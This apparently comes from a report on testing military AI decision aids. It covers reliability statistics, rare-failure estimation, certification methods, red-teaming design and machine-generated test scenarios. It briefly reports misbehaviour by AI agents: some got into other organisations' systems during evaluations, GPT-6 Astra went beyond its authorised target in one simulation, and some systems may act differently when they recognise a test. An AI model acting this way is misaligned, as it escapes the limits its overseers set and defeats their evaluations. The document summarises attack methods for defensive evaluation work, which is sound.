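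That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent would require 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would show that a fleet matches human drivers. Kalra and Paddock call that a theoretical minimum, because real fleets will injure some people. Estimating the injury rate to within 20 percent would take about 125 million miles.

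The problem is worse for software that keeps an aircraft in the air. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single copy of a program that just met it would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few for a sound estimate.

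Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly. Their flight-control program takes ten inputs a second, so testers can't test it faster than it runs in flight. If a system takes one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the same proof takes 1.3 years. Decision aids are closer to this case, since a planning assistant might handle in a night the requests that a staff would send it in a month. But someone still has to decide whether each answer was right, and Butler and Finelli point out that this often takes longer than running the test.

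For a targeting aid, that marking may be the largest part of the testing work. If an aid proposed 1,000 targets a day for 38 days, it would propose 38,000 in all. To show that it would make fewer than one catastrophic mistake on average over those 38 days, testers would need 114,000 trials without such a mistake. If an analyst spent ten minutes establishing what each target really was, the marking would take 19,000 hours, or nine and a half working years.

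Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approached the problem from the user's side. A commander wants to know how likely the system is to keep working, which is a different matter from a confidence limit. Their best-known result is that, with no prior knowledge, a clean record of n tests gives only about an even chance of surviving n more. One way to derive it is to suppose that, before testing, every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely. After n clean trials, the chance that the next k are also clean is then

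(n + 1) ÷ (n + k + 1)

When k equals n, this probability is just over one half, so an assistant that has passed 3,000 trials would have about an even chance of getting through its next 3,000 requests without a failure. At 5,000 requests a day, that is about 14 hours of use. For a 99 percent chance of a full day without a failure, it would need to pass about 495,000 trials.

Few prospective buyers would start out knowing so little about a system. But earlier evidence improves the odds substantially only if it is comparable in size to the test. If the developer's own trials provided as much evidence as another 3,000 clean ones, the chance of 3,000 more successes would rise from a half to two thirds.

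Fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini report test data from a command and control system whose engineers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the rarer ones that remain take a long time to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the engineers need a long run without failures afterwards to trust it. This is a bigger worry with a language model, because retraining it or rewording its instructions can change its answers to unrelated requests.

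IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level. But as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes, another part of the standard recognises that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Armed forces don't always need ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because a more sophisticated system may protect its users from the enemy. A logistics officer who reads every summary may accept one error in 1,000. A few thousand trials can support a claim of that error rate, but not a claim that a targeting aid will almost never list a school as a barracks.

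### Why 5,000 trials can be worth 320

All these figures assume independent trials. Test teams rarely have 5,000 different scenarios, though, because each one takes work to write and mark. More typically, they have 100 scenarios and run each one 50 times because the model's answers vary.

Runs of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ. At ρ = 0, a failure in one run says nothing about the next run of that scenario. At ρ = 1, all runs of a scenario end the same way. With m runs of each scenario,

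effective number of trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, an illustrative value, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.3 = 15.7. The 5,000 trials are then worth about 320 independent ones. More repetition barely helps, because 100 scenarios can never be worth more than 100 ÷ 0.3, or about 333 trials, however often the team runs them. It does much better to spread the same 5,000 runs over more scenarios:

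| Scenarios | Runs of each | Effective trials at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 33 |
| 100 | 50 | 318 |
| 500 | 10 | 1,351 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2,273 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |

If all 5,000 runs in the 100-scenario plan are clean, the limit on the failure rate is about 0.9 percent instead of 0.06 percent. At 5,000 queries a day, that allows up to 47 failures instead of three. The 0.9 percent is rough because the formula is meant for averages, and with a clean record the right limit also depends on how failures cluster. Testers also can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because the results don't vary. They have to use an estimate from an earlier version that did fail, or assume the worst case, ρ = 1, in which the 5,000 runs count as only 100 trials and the limit is 3 percent.

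Repeated runs still help to find failures that occur only occasionally in a scenario. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it always chose its highest-scoring next word. When it chose at random in the usual way and gave 10,000 answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For the safest model, Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

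An automated judge marked the answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, that would be enough to mark 63 percent of requests as having produced a harmful answer, so the true shares may be lower. Still, a tester who asks once and sees a refusal has learned little about what the thousandth user will see. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a tester who runs one wording 50 times learns more about that wording than about the request.

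Testers also need to separate variation that matters from variation that doesn't. O'Brien suggests repeating identical prompts, counting the different answers and marking each as acceptable or not. Ten differently worded summaries may all be fine, but alternating between a right and a wrong answer is a problem. She also describes asking "Are you sure?" after an answer to see whether the model abandons a correct one. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, doesn't reliably reduce failures. In the repeated-inference study, three of four models failed about as often at every temperature tried, and the fourth, GPT-OSS 20B, failed less often as the temperature rose.

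Long tasks further reduce the number of independent trials. In an agent's task, each output becomes the next input, and Richard and colleagues point out that this changes what repeated trials mean. An early misreading can spoil every later step, so the steps are not independent. Suppose testers watch an agent take 3,000 steps without a mistake. If each task has 20 steps, they have seen 150 tasks, and the limit on the failure rate per task is 2 percent. If each task has 500 steps, they have seen only six, and the limit is 39 percent. Treating the 3,000 steps as independent trials would hide this difference.

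When an agent remembers earlier work, its trials are independent only if the testers wipe its memory before each one. But then they are testing the agent without the memories it will have in service.

### Estimating failures too rare to see

Testers can learn more from the same number of trials by giving important kinds of request extra trials and then weighting the results by each kind's true share of use. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. If a dangerous kind of request makes up 1 percent of use, 3,000 random trials include about 30 of that kind. Thirty trials with no failures show only that the failure rate on such requests is below about 10 percent. If the team instead runs 3,000 trials of that kind with no failures, the limit falls to 0.1 percent, and those failures would make up at most 0.001 percent of all use.

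Importance sampling makes the failures themselves more common, then corrects for having done so. Angell and colleagues built an unsafe version of each model. They compared its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, on safe and unsafe examples, and added the difference while it wrote. This makes bad answers frequent. Each bad answer then counts by the ratio

weight = probability under the real model ÷ probability under the unsafe version

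Suppose the real model gives a certain bad answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it half the time. Each time the unsafe version gives that answer then counts as one five-thousandth of a failure. Angell and colleagues matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

The comparison is weakest at these low rates, because 10,000 brute-force samples would contain only about one such failure. The method also depends on the unsafe version being able to give every bad answer the real model can give. It requires access to the model's internals, which buyers usually have only for open-weight models. Each estimate covers one prompt, so testers still have to choose the prompts.

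Related work estimates the probability of failure on random inputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the probability that a model's top choice for the next word is a specified unlikely word. One method, importance sampling, looks for inputs that trigger the word, so it is at least as hard as finding an example. The alternative, which needs no example, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and calculates how much of it falls in the region that would produce the word.

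Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, checked both approaches against known probabilities, found by running about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model. These ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. For the rarest words, input search often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero. Activation fitting overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest words.

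The researchers' new method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, just as five successive one-in-ten steps make a one-in-100,000 event. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more from word to word, and some were serious underestimates. The best method depended on how much each kind of mistake mattered. A tester who fears missing a danger would prefer the method that overestimates, and one who needs to avoid false alarms would prefer the new one.

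These results come from conditions very different from those in a command system. The models had one, two or four layers, while commercial models have far more. The failure was a single word, which software can recognise automatically, whereas a recommendation to hit the wrong bridge could take thousands of forms.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst query in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They start by measuring, for each test query, the probability that the model gives the bad answer, even if that probability is tiny. Then they take the ten queries with the highest probabilities and fit a line:

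log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = a × ψ + b, where ψ = −log(−log p)

Extending the line past the data gives estimates for queries rarer than any in the test. Suppose that, among 1,000 test queries, the one most likely to draw the bad answer has a one in 100 chance of doing so, and the tenth most likely has a one in 10,000 chance. As powers of ten, these chances are 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent halves when queries become ten times rarer. If it keeps halving, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a one in 10 chance, and the worst of 100,000 about one in three. A team could therefore see no bad answers in its test and still have good reason to expect one in service.

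Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Of all their forecasts of the worst query for these requests, 72 percent were that close and 34 percent were underestimates. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the true probability could be one in 100 when the forecast is one in 1,000, but no count of clean trials could have given even an estimate that rough.

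They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same source. In the chemical tests this was true by design, because one model wrote all the queries for a substance from the same instruction. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the forecast on less tidy data, using real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models.

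Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions that can fail. The first is that the highest scores continue along a straight line. The second is that the test set includes every kind of input the model will receive in service. If a rare kind is missing, the line describes only the others. For example, if one prompt in 100 million makes a model misbehave, a test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while ten billion prompts in service would contain about 100. Fitting the line differently would not solve this problem if scores on common inputs carry little information about scores on rare ones.

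Their solution is to retrain the model so that its worst scores can be predicted from its ordinary ones. In two artificial settings, a game about keeping a password secret and a simulated maze with traps, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, the typical improvement was about threefold. The retraining needs examples of the rare inputs, so it doesn't protect against kinds that nobody has collected. An armed force would also have to retrain a model it may not own, and then test it again.

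### Guarantees and their conditions

Some researchers go further and use statistical certification to give a formal guarantee about a language model. They write a program that generates prompts, for instance by filling templates with facts from a database and adding distracting text. They then draw prompts from it, mark the model's answers and calculate an exact confidence limit on the failure rate. With ten failures in 1,000 prompts, they could certify a failure rate below about 1.7 percent. The mathematics is the same as for a test record with no failures, but the program defines exactly which prompts the limit covers.

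Another approach, the conformal method, controls when a model answers. Testers record the model's confidence scores on a set of graded examples and choose a cut-off below which the model says it doesn't know. They can set the cut-off so that, on average, at most 1 percent of all requests draw a wrong answer. This limit holds even if the confidence scores are poor, but the model then refuses more often.

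A third, "erase-and-check", deals with attackers who add text to the end of a forbidden request to get it past a filter. The software removes words from the end one at a time and runs the filter on every shortened version. If the attacker added no more words than the software removes, one of those versions is the original request, so the filter does at least as well as it would have without the attack.

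| Guarantee | What it says | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical certificate | The failure rate is below a stated limit, with 95% confidence | Requests in service come from the same source as the generated prompts, and the marking is right |
| Conformal cut-off | Wrong answers stay below a chosen share on average | New requests resemble the marked examples, and the model hasn't changed |
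| Erase-and-check | Added text can't lower the filter's detection rate | The attacker only adds text, up to a set length, and the filter recognises the plain request |

The last guarantee gives little protection against a false cargo manifest in an intelligence database, because the officer's request is harmless and the false information is in the document. The conformal cut-off holds only on average across all requests, so an assistant could meet it while getting most questions about air defences wrong.

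Testers can extend a certificate to cover a different mix of requests. If no kind of request becomes more than k times as common as it was in the test, and the failure rate within each kind stays the same, the overall failure rate can't rise by more than a factor of k. In the invented headquarters example, war made conflicting reports 20 times as common, and no other kind grew as much. The peacetime failure rate of 0.28 percent therefore guaranteed a wartime rate below 5.6 percent, and the actual rate was 2.35 percent. There is no guarantee if war brings a kind of request that the test didn't include, because k is then infinite. An enemy who can repeat a planted text at will can also make k very large.

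In 2024 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced AI Quantified, a programme to develop mathematics that could guarantee what an AI system can do and explain when it will fail. The guarantees are meant to cover whole classes of problems as well as single ones. If the programme succeeds, testers could rely less on counting trials. They would still have to show that a military staff's requests belong to the class the guarantee covers, which is much easier for a scheduling tool than for an assistant that officers can ask anything.

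## What does red-teaming find, and what does it miss?

A random sample of ordinary requests will rarely include the few that make a model fail badly. Red-teamers look for those few by trying prompts, documents and situations that they expect to cause trouble. Because they pick hard cases, their success rate doesn't show how often the system will fail in normal use. *CART* (2026), which describes an automated red-teaming method, gives the same warning about its own results.

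### What a finding proves

Suppose a red team gets a headquarters assistant to report a destroyed bridge as intact, and gets the same result when it repeats the test. This proves that the assistant can make the mistake, however many correct answers it gives later, but doesn't show how common the mistake is.

A clean result is harder to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's laboratory, shows that its value depends on two probabilities. One, q₁, is the chance that the team would find a failure if the system were dangerous. The other, q₀, is the chance that it would report one even if the system were acceptable. When the team finds nothing, the odds that the system is dangerous are multiplied by

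(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one clean result cuts the odds that the system is unacceptable to a ninth of what they were. If q₁ is still 0.9 but the team is so skilled or so strict that it also reports a failure in 85 percent of acceptable systems, one clean result cuts the odds by only a third. Five clean results from the second team lower the odds less than one from the first.

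Kaur invented these values to show how the formula works. To measure q₁ for a real team, organisers need to give the team a model known to have the fault and record how often the team finds it. Kaur observes that developers often build such models but almost never publish the detection rate. The rate may overstate how often the team would find the fault in the real system if that system behaves differently when it recognises a test.

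Organisers also have to count trials correctly. A red-teamer who sends 100 prompts, basing each one on the last answer, has completed one trial. If 200 people each independently made one such attempt and none succeeded, the rule of three would put the next person's chance of success below about 1.5 percent. Counting their 20,000 prompts as separate trials would give 0.015 percent, which is far too low.

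### How organisers design an exercise

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 of them run by people and 190 automated. They found thirteen ways in which the instructions differed. These are the main ones:

| Choice | Range in practice |
|---|---|
| Who takes part | From lay volunteers to licensed professionals and security specialists |
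| What they attack | From a text chatbot to a deployed agent with tools |
| What they may do | From strict limits to orders to ignore ethical constraints |
| What counts as a failure | From no definition to a list of categories with criteria for each |
| Who judges the results | From the person who wrote the prompt to separate judges |
| When it stops | After 30 minutes to two weeks, at a fixed number of prompts, or when a set criterion is met |
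| What participants get | Fixed pay, prize money or a chance to contribute to AI safety |

The hardest choice in red-teaming a military decision aid is probably how to define failure. A red-teamer can easily show that an assistant invented a grid reference, but two experienced officers may disagree about whether a proposed reserve position is a mistake. Limits on what participants may do matter for AI agents as well as people. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's own evaluations, agents got into other organisations' systems.

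Feffer and colleagues then tested how much the instructions matter. They rewrote the instructions from five real exercises to name different harms in more or less detail, which gave 45 versions. An attacking model wrote prompts from each version and sent them to five open models. Across 20,812 usable results, attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4 percent when they did not. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined the harms, at 15.1 percent compared with 18.7 percent without definitions.

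Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (about 1.31). The effects of examples and definitions are less certain because each came as a fixed part of the five original texts, so something else in those texts may explain them. The attackers and the judge were also models, and people may respond to instructions differently.

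The organisers of a red-teaming exercise largely decide in advance which failures it can find. If they ask participants to look for biased advice, a report that mentions no false coordinates is very weak evidence that the system never gives them.

### The Pentagon's medical exercise

In autumn 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, ran an exercise on language models for military medicine. The models summarised clinical notes and answered questions as a medical adviser. According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025), the organisers invited military clinicians and healthcare analysts to volunteer and told them to simulate real situations with fictional patients. They also hid the names of the three models to prevent bias.

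More than 200 people took part and reported over 800 findings. The Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) describes these as potential biases and vulnerabilities. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that they included demographic bias, but officials shared little else.

Neither account gives the number of prompts, so the failure rate can't be calculated. If each participant wrote ten prompts, 800 findings would mean that 40 percent of prompts exposed a problem. At 100 prompts each, it would be 4 percent. The accounts also leave out how many findings were duplicates, how serious they were and how the three models compared. AI developers commonly omit such figures too. Kaur checked nine of their public documents and found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials.

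*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* is an example of fuller reporting, from a civilian exercise. The organisers put at least one clinician and one computer scientist at each table, gave them prewritten clinical notes and released the data. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, a review, reports that 20.1 percent of the responses were inappropriate and that 51.3 percent of those contained hallucinations, which is about one in ten of all responses. However, participants had written the prompts to provoke bad answers.

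The Pentagon planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers, and to write a playbook so that other parts of the department could run their own exercises. Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* reports that in an earlier exercise, in 2024, the Pentagon paid people to find bias in open-source chatbots. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes Pentagon programmes as pilots and recommends red-teaming before deployment.

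The medical results are weak evidence about command or intelligence tools, because clinicians can recognise a dangerous dose and they tested two well-defined tasks. Results for a targeting aid may well be classified, since a list of its weaknesses would help an enemy.

### Estimating what the team missed

Organisers can plot a discovery curve, which shows how many different kinds of failure a team has found after a given number of probes, or attempts. The curve usually rises quickly and then flattens as the team keeps running into failures it has already seen. Its slope is the chance that the next probe will reveal a new kind. Testers can estimate it as they estimate unseen kinds of request, by dividing the number of kinds found exactly once by the number of probes. This is the Good-Turing rule, applied here to an invented campaign:

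| Probes so far | Kinds of failure found | Kinds found exactly once | Chance that the next probe finds a new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 70 | 45 | 9.0% |
| 1,000 | 105 | 52 | 5.2% |
| 2,000 | 145 | 60 | 3.0% |

The rule works because, if the probes had come in random order, any of the 2,000 could equally well have been the last. Sixty of them found a kind of failure that none of the other 1,999 found, so the last probe would have had a 60 in 2,000 chance of finding a new kind. The 2,000 includes probes that caused no failure. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) sets out this version of the rule, in which only the "interesting" items count as discoveries.

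At 3 percent, the team should expect fewer than 30 new kinds of failure from another 1,000 probes. The 3 percent could come from a few fairly common kinds or from thousands of very rare ones, and the rule doesn't measure how serious they are.

The estimate can also be some way off. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a bound on the error:

error ≤ 1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) ÷ N)

N is the number of probes and γ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 2,000 probes and γ = 0.05, the error could be up to 11 percentage points, so the true chance could be as high as 14 percent. Guaranteeing an error below one point would take roughly 257,000 probes. But the bound has to hold for every possible mix of failures, so the usual error is much smaller.

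How testers decide what counts as a kind can bias the estimate. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) explains that, in its own use of the rule, counting near-duplicates as separate kinds makes the estimate too high. Putting every false statement about bridges in one group lowers the estimate, but that group may contain several different faults.

The rule also wrongly assumes that probes are independent. When red-teamers find a weakness, they usually try it again in other ways, so fewer kinds of weakness appear only once and the estimate comes out too low. Organisers can avoid this by counting teams instead of probes. If 20 teams work separately and 60 kinds are each found by only one team, then each team found, on average, three kinds that no other team did. Another team like them should also find about three new kinds.

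### Why an enemy is a different source

As with requests, the estimate holds only if the next probe comes from the same source as the earlier ones. If clinicians wrote the first 2,000 probes, the 3 percent applies to another probe by a similar clinician under the same instructions. A hostile intelligence service has different knowledge, aims and time available. It will also repeat whatever works, so it could rely entirely on a failure that the red team would find once in a million probes.

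Even among automated attackers, results vary widely. *X-AgentRed* (2026) compares three methods for finding harmful scenarios in the same four agents, which found 192, 105 and 27. An organiser who used only the third might have concluded that the agents had few faults.

Organisers can narrow the gap by using people who know how a particular enemy works, and by estimating the chance of finding something new separately for each kind of attacker. If that chance is 5 percent for intelligence officers and 1 percent for software engineers, the next hours of testing are better spent with the officers. But nobody can check how closely these people resemble the real enemy. Kaur compared two public sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found them clearly different, but knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

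The system being tested can also change. Richard and colleagues note that an agent's weaknesses arise partly from how its reasoning, tools, memory and outside data interact. A red team that tests only the interfaces listed at the design stage will therefore miss some weaknesses.

### People and software as red-teamers

Automated red-teaming takes few resources to run. Feffer and colleagues' main attacking model fits on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory, and the design called for 22,500 attacks. By contrast, the Pentagon's 200 volunteers, who were clinicians and analysts, would have spent 100 hours in total if each had worked for only 30 minutes.

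Checking the results takes up much of the time that automated red-teaming saves. The automated judge rated about 17 percent of the attacks, or roughly 3,600, as successful. At five minutes each, an expert would need 300 hours to confirm them, and in a military setting that expert might be a targeting officer.

Automated red-teaming tools also tend to repeat themselves. *SIRAJ* (2025) reports that 30 test cases written by a baseline method led to only 6.68 different harmful outcomes. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an attacking model learned from its results over several rounds. By round 12, its prompts for each kind of behaviour had become 37 to 39 percent less varied, but its success rate had stayed above the starting level, so an organiser who looked only at that rate would have missed the loss of variety. The evidence is limited to three runs with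 no comparison group, and part of the decline in variety disappeared when the researchers compared prompts of similar length.

Better methods can reduce this problem. The most productive method in *X-AgentRed* also tried about three times as many different tools as the second most productive. The adaptive approach in *CART* found more failures than replaying a fixed set of cases on every model where the researchers could compare the two.

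These studies compare automated methods with each other, so they don't show whether people find more variety. The civilian medical exercise suggests that people contribute different kinds of knowledge. Clinicians there provided ethically difficult cases from practice, and technical participants knew more about the limits of the models. Software is also trained on text about medicine and war, but that text is less likely to mention that a particular headquarters uses the same abbreviation for two different units.

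A fair comparison would measure human and automated red-teaming in the same way. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts confirmed, unique failures per unit of time, and separately measures how many threat categories a method covers, how often a failure recurs and how many reports are false alarms. Organisers could apply these measures to human teams and add the hours experts spend on checking.

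### Do fixes go beyond the cases found?

Critics of red-teaming say that developers only patch the examples they receive. Kaur points out that a model can learn to refuse a particular wording without learning to avoid the harm, and published attacks succeed by putting the same request in a different form. GPT-6 Astra's results are consistent with this. It never went beyond its authorised target in OpenAI's test, which drew on a past incident, but it did in a different simulation by AISI.

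Some fixes generalise. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) trained a filter on one example of each of several attack strategies, plus similar examples generated by a model. The filter cut attack success by a factor of more than 240 on attacks of the same sort, and more than 15 on a separate set of different attacks. This is good evidence for filters that block forbidden requests, but it is less relevant when an officer asks a legitimate question about a ship's cargo, because there is nothing to block.

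Changing the software around a model can prevent more errors than training the model on the failures a red team finds. For example, a red team might find that an assistant relied on an old bridge survey when a newer damage report was available. Training the model on that example may correct only that case. If engineers instead make the software show the date of every source and warn about newer ones, the fix helps with every document that has a correct date.

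Narrower fixes can still be worthwhile. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 probes in the invented campaign caused a failure, a rate of 30 percent. If developers fully fixed all 145 kinds of failure, including versions nobody tried, and caused no new faults, only about 3 percent of the same team's probes would cause a failure. That is the estimated chance that a probe hits a kind not yet found. The fixes would help much less against an enemy, who will search for the remaining failures.

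Organisers can test how far fixes generalise by withholding some findings from developers. They might report 100 of the 145 kinds of fault, wait for the fixes and then retest all 145. If the other 45 have also become rarer, the fixes work beyond the reported cases. The developers should then receive the remaining 45, because no one should field a system with known faults that its makers have never seen. After those repairs, a new team has to attack the system, because the developers have now seen all the original findings.

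## Can machine-written scenarios and machine graders widen coverage?

All the methods described so far are limited by expert time, because experts have to write the scenarios and judge the answers. Language models can do both jobs cheaply, so a team could run a million tests instead of a thousand. The extra tests help testers find failures, but they are much weaker evidence that failures are rare, because the model writing the scenarios may keep leaving out the same situations and the model grading the answers makes mistakes.

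### How the pipeline works

Suppose testers want to check an assistant that tells a headquarters which supply routes are open. An automated test could work like this:

1. An expert writes a seed scenario, or picks a passage of doctrine, such as the rules for moving fuel convoys past a damaged bridge.
2. A language model writes hundreds of variants, changing the weather, the units, the order in which reports arrive and which report is wrong.
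3. Software removes duplicates and impossible cases, such as a convoy that covers 400 miles in an hour. A person or another model then judges whether the remaining scenarios are realistic.
4. The assistant answers each scenario, usually several times because its answers vary.
5. Software checks what it can, for example whether the proposed route crosses a destroyed bridge. A second model, the grader, marks the rest against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria.
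6. A search program notes which variants caused failures and asks the generator for more like them.

Grading is easier if the program sets the facts before the generator writes the text. For example, it might specify that the north bridge is down, then prompt the generator for five reports, two of which wrongly describe the bridge as open. Testers then know the right answer, although they still need to check a sample of the reports to see whether the generator followed its instructions.

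Defence researchers have done this with radio signals. In *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness* (2024), Freeman, Adams and colleagues describe work for the Pentagon's operational test office that included a program for generating synthetic signals. Each signal comes with a correct label because the program chose what to transmit. They concluded that building a test system for classifiers is fairly straightforward software engineering, but one for generative AI needs more research on metrics, datasets and how to weigh results from tasks with competing goals.

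In *The Impact of Generative AI on Test & Evaluation*, a June 2025 workshop paper, Freeman, Robert and Wojton expect generative AI to write realistic operational scenarios earlier in a programme and to include edge cases that people would overlook, but they offer no measurements. The Pentagon has promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" for Agent Network, but Richard and colleagues note that some methods for testing such agents are not yet validated and that some of the evidence needed has no candidate method. Nobody appears to have published results from testing a military language model with both machine-written scenarios and machine graders.

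### Searching for the likeliest failure

The search step is most developed for machines that engineers can simulate. In adaptive stress testing, a program learns by trial and error which disturbances, such as gusts or sensor noise, make a simulated system fail. It looks for the most probable route to failure. If xₜ is the disturbance at step t, the program tries to maximise

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T), provided the run ends in failure

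Suppose an aircraft would collide after either one gust that has a one in 100,000 chance or three ordinary gusts in a row, each with a 10 percent chance. The three gusts together have a one in 1,000 chance, so a search for the likeliest failure should select them. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) says researchers introduced this search method to find the likeliest paths to a mid-air collision for a prototype collision avoidance system. The method needs no access to a system's internal workings, so in principle testers could use it on closed commercial models.

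The probabilities are hard to estimate for a headquarters assistant. Engineers have records of how often gusts of a given strength occur, but nobody has comparable figures for how often an ally will send a report with the wrong date. An operational profile could supply rough values for common requests. Without probabilities, the program can still search for failures but can't tell likely ones from far-fetched ones. Even with good probabilities, the probability of the most likely failure is only a lower bound on the total failure rate, because the assistant may fail in many other ways.

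A search can also keep finding the same failure. *Dynasto* (2026) describes a search for failures in automated driving that varies both the starting positions and the behaviour of other vehicles. With the same test budget, the search found 60 to 70 percent more valid failures than a simpler learned search, and about 20 percent more clusters of similar failures than a different baseline. The two percentages can't be compared directly, but a buyer can learn more about coverage from the number of clusters than from the number of failures.

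Some search methods also rely on assumptions about where failures occur. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) explains that adaptive random testing assumes failing cases form connected regions, and proposes a method that lets testers specify in advance which values are likely to cause trouble. Such assumptions are reasonable for a robot that struggles on steep slopes, but a language model's failures can be scattered, so searching around a known failure can miss others.

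### More tests with the same gaps

Running a generator for longer won't cover a kind of situation that it never produces. Suppose such situations make up 1 percent of an assistant's wartime work, and the assistant gets half of them wrong and everything else right. Its true failure rate is 0.5 percent, but it would pass a million generated tests without a failure. The rule of three would then put its failure rate below 0.0003 percent, when the true rate is more than 1,600 times higher.

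This risk is greater when the generator and the system under test were trained on similar text, as most commercial language models probably were. Their training data will include plenty of published doctrine and very few garbled messages from a unit under fire. The generator will therefore tend to write tidy reports, which the system is also most likely to handle well. Variants of one seed are also correlated, like repeated runs of one scenario, so extra variants add little evidence.

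The evidence for this is indirect. The automated red-teaming studies described earlier show that generators repeat themselves, but they didn't measure how much of the repetition comes from shared training data.

In the radio work, the generator's settings strongly affected coverage. The dataset that Freeman, Adams and their team generated contained every pair of feature levels when they used the full range of centre frequencies, but only 17.5 percent of the pairs when they used a modified range. They could detect the missing pairs because they had a list of the features and their levels, which testers of a general-purpose model lack.

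Testers can instead compare generated scenarios with real ones. They might hold back 300 requests from an exercise and ask experts to look for a generated scenario of the same kind as each. If 30 requests have no match, the generator misses roughly 10 percent of what staff asked in that exercise. Seed scenarios from several experts would help fill the gaps. A generator from a different developer would also help, though developers' training data overlap, so it may miss some of the same requests.

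The realism filter can make the gaps worse. In a driving simulator, physics determines whether a car's path is possible. A model that filters text has to rely on resemblance to its training data, so it may discard strange but real events. Before 2026, such a filter might well have rejected a scenario in which a chatbot's cargo report nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship. With no filter, testers waste effort on absurd cases, and the system being tested may recognise the test and behave differently. A sensible compromise is for experts to review a sample of the rejected scenarios as well as the accepted ones.

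### How machine graders go wrong

In model-graded testing, one model scores another's outputs. O'Brien considers this suitable for simple tasks with one correct answer, such as recalling a fact or listing items. She suggests a jury of experts for summaries, reasoning and ambiguous questions, and much staff work falls into this group.

Machine graders do best when they check one clearly stated criterion. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, gave 18 models 2,458 pairs of an output and a criterion and compared their verdicts with human labels. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of met and unmet criteria that a grader identifies correctly, on which guessing scores 50.

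| Material | Average length | Best model | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | 7,100 tokens | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| Records of coding agents | 49,400 tokens | 89.4 | 90.5 |

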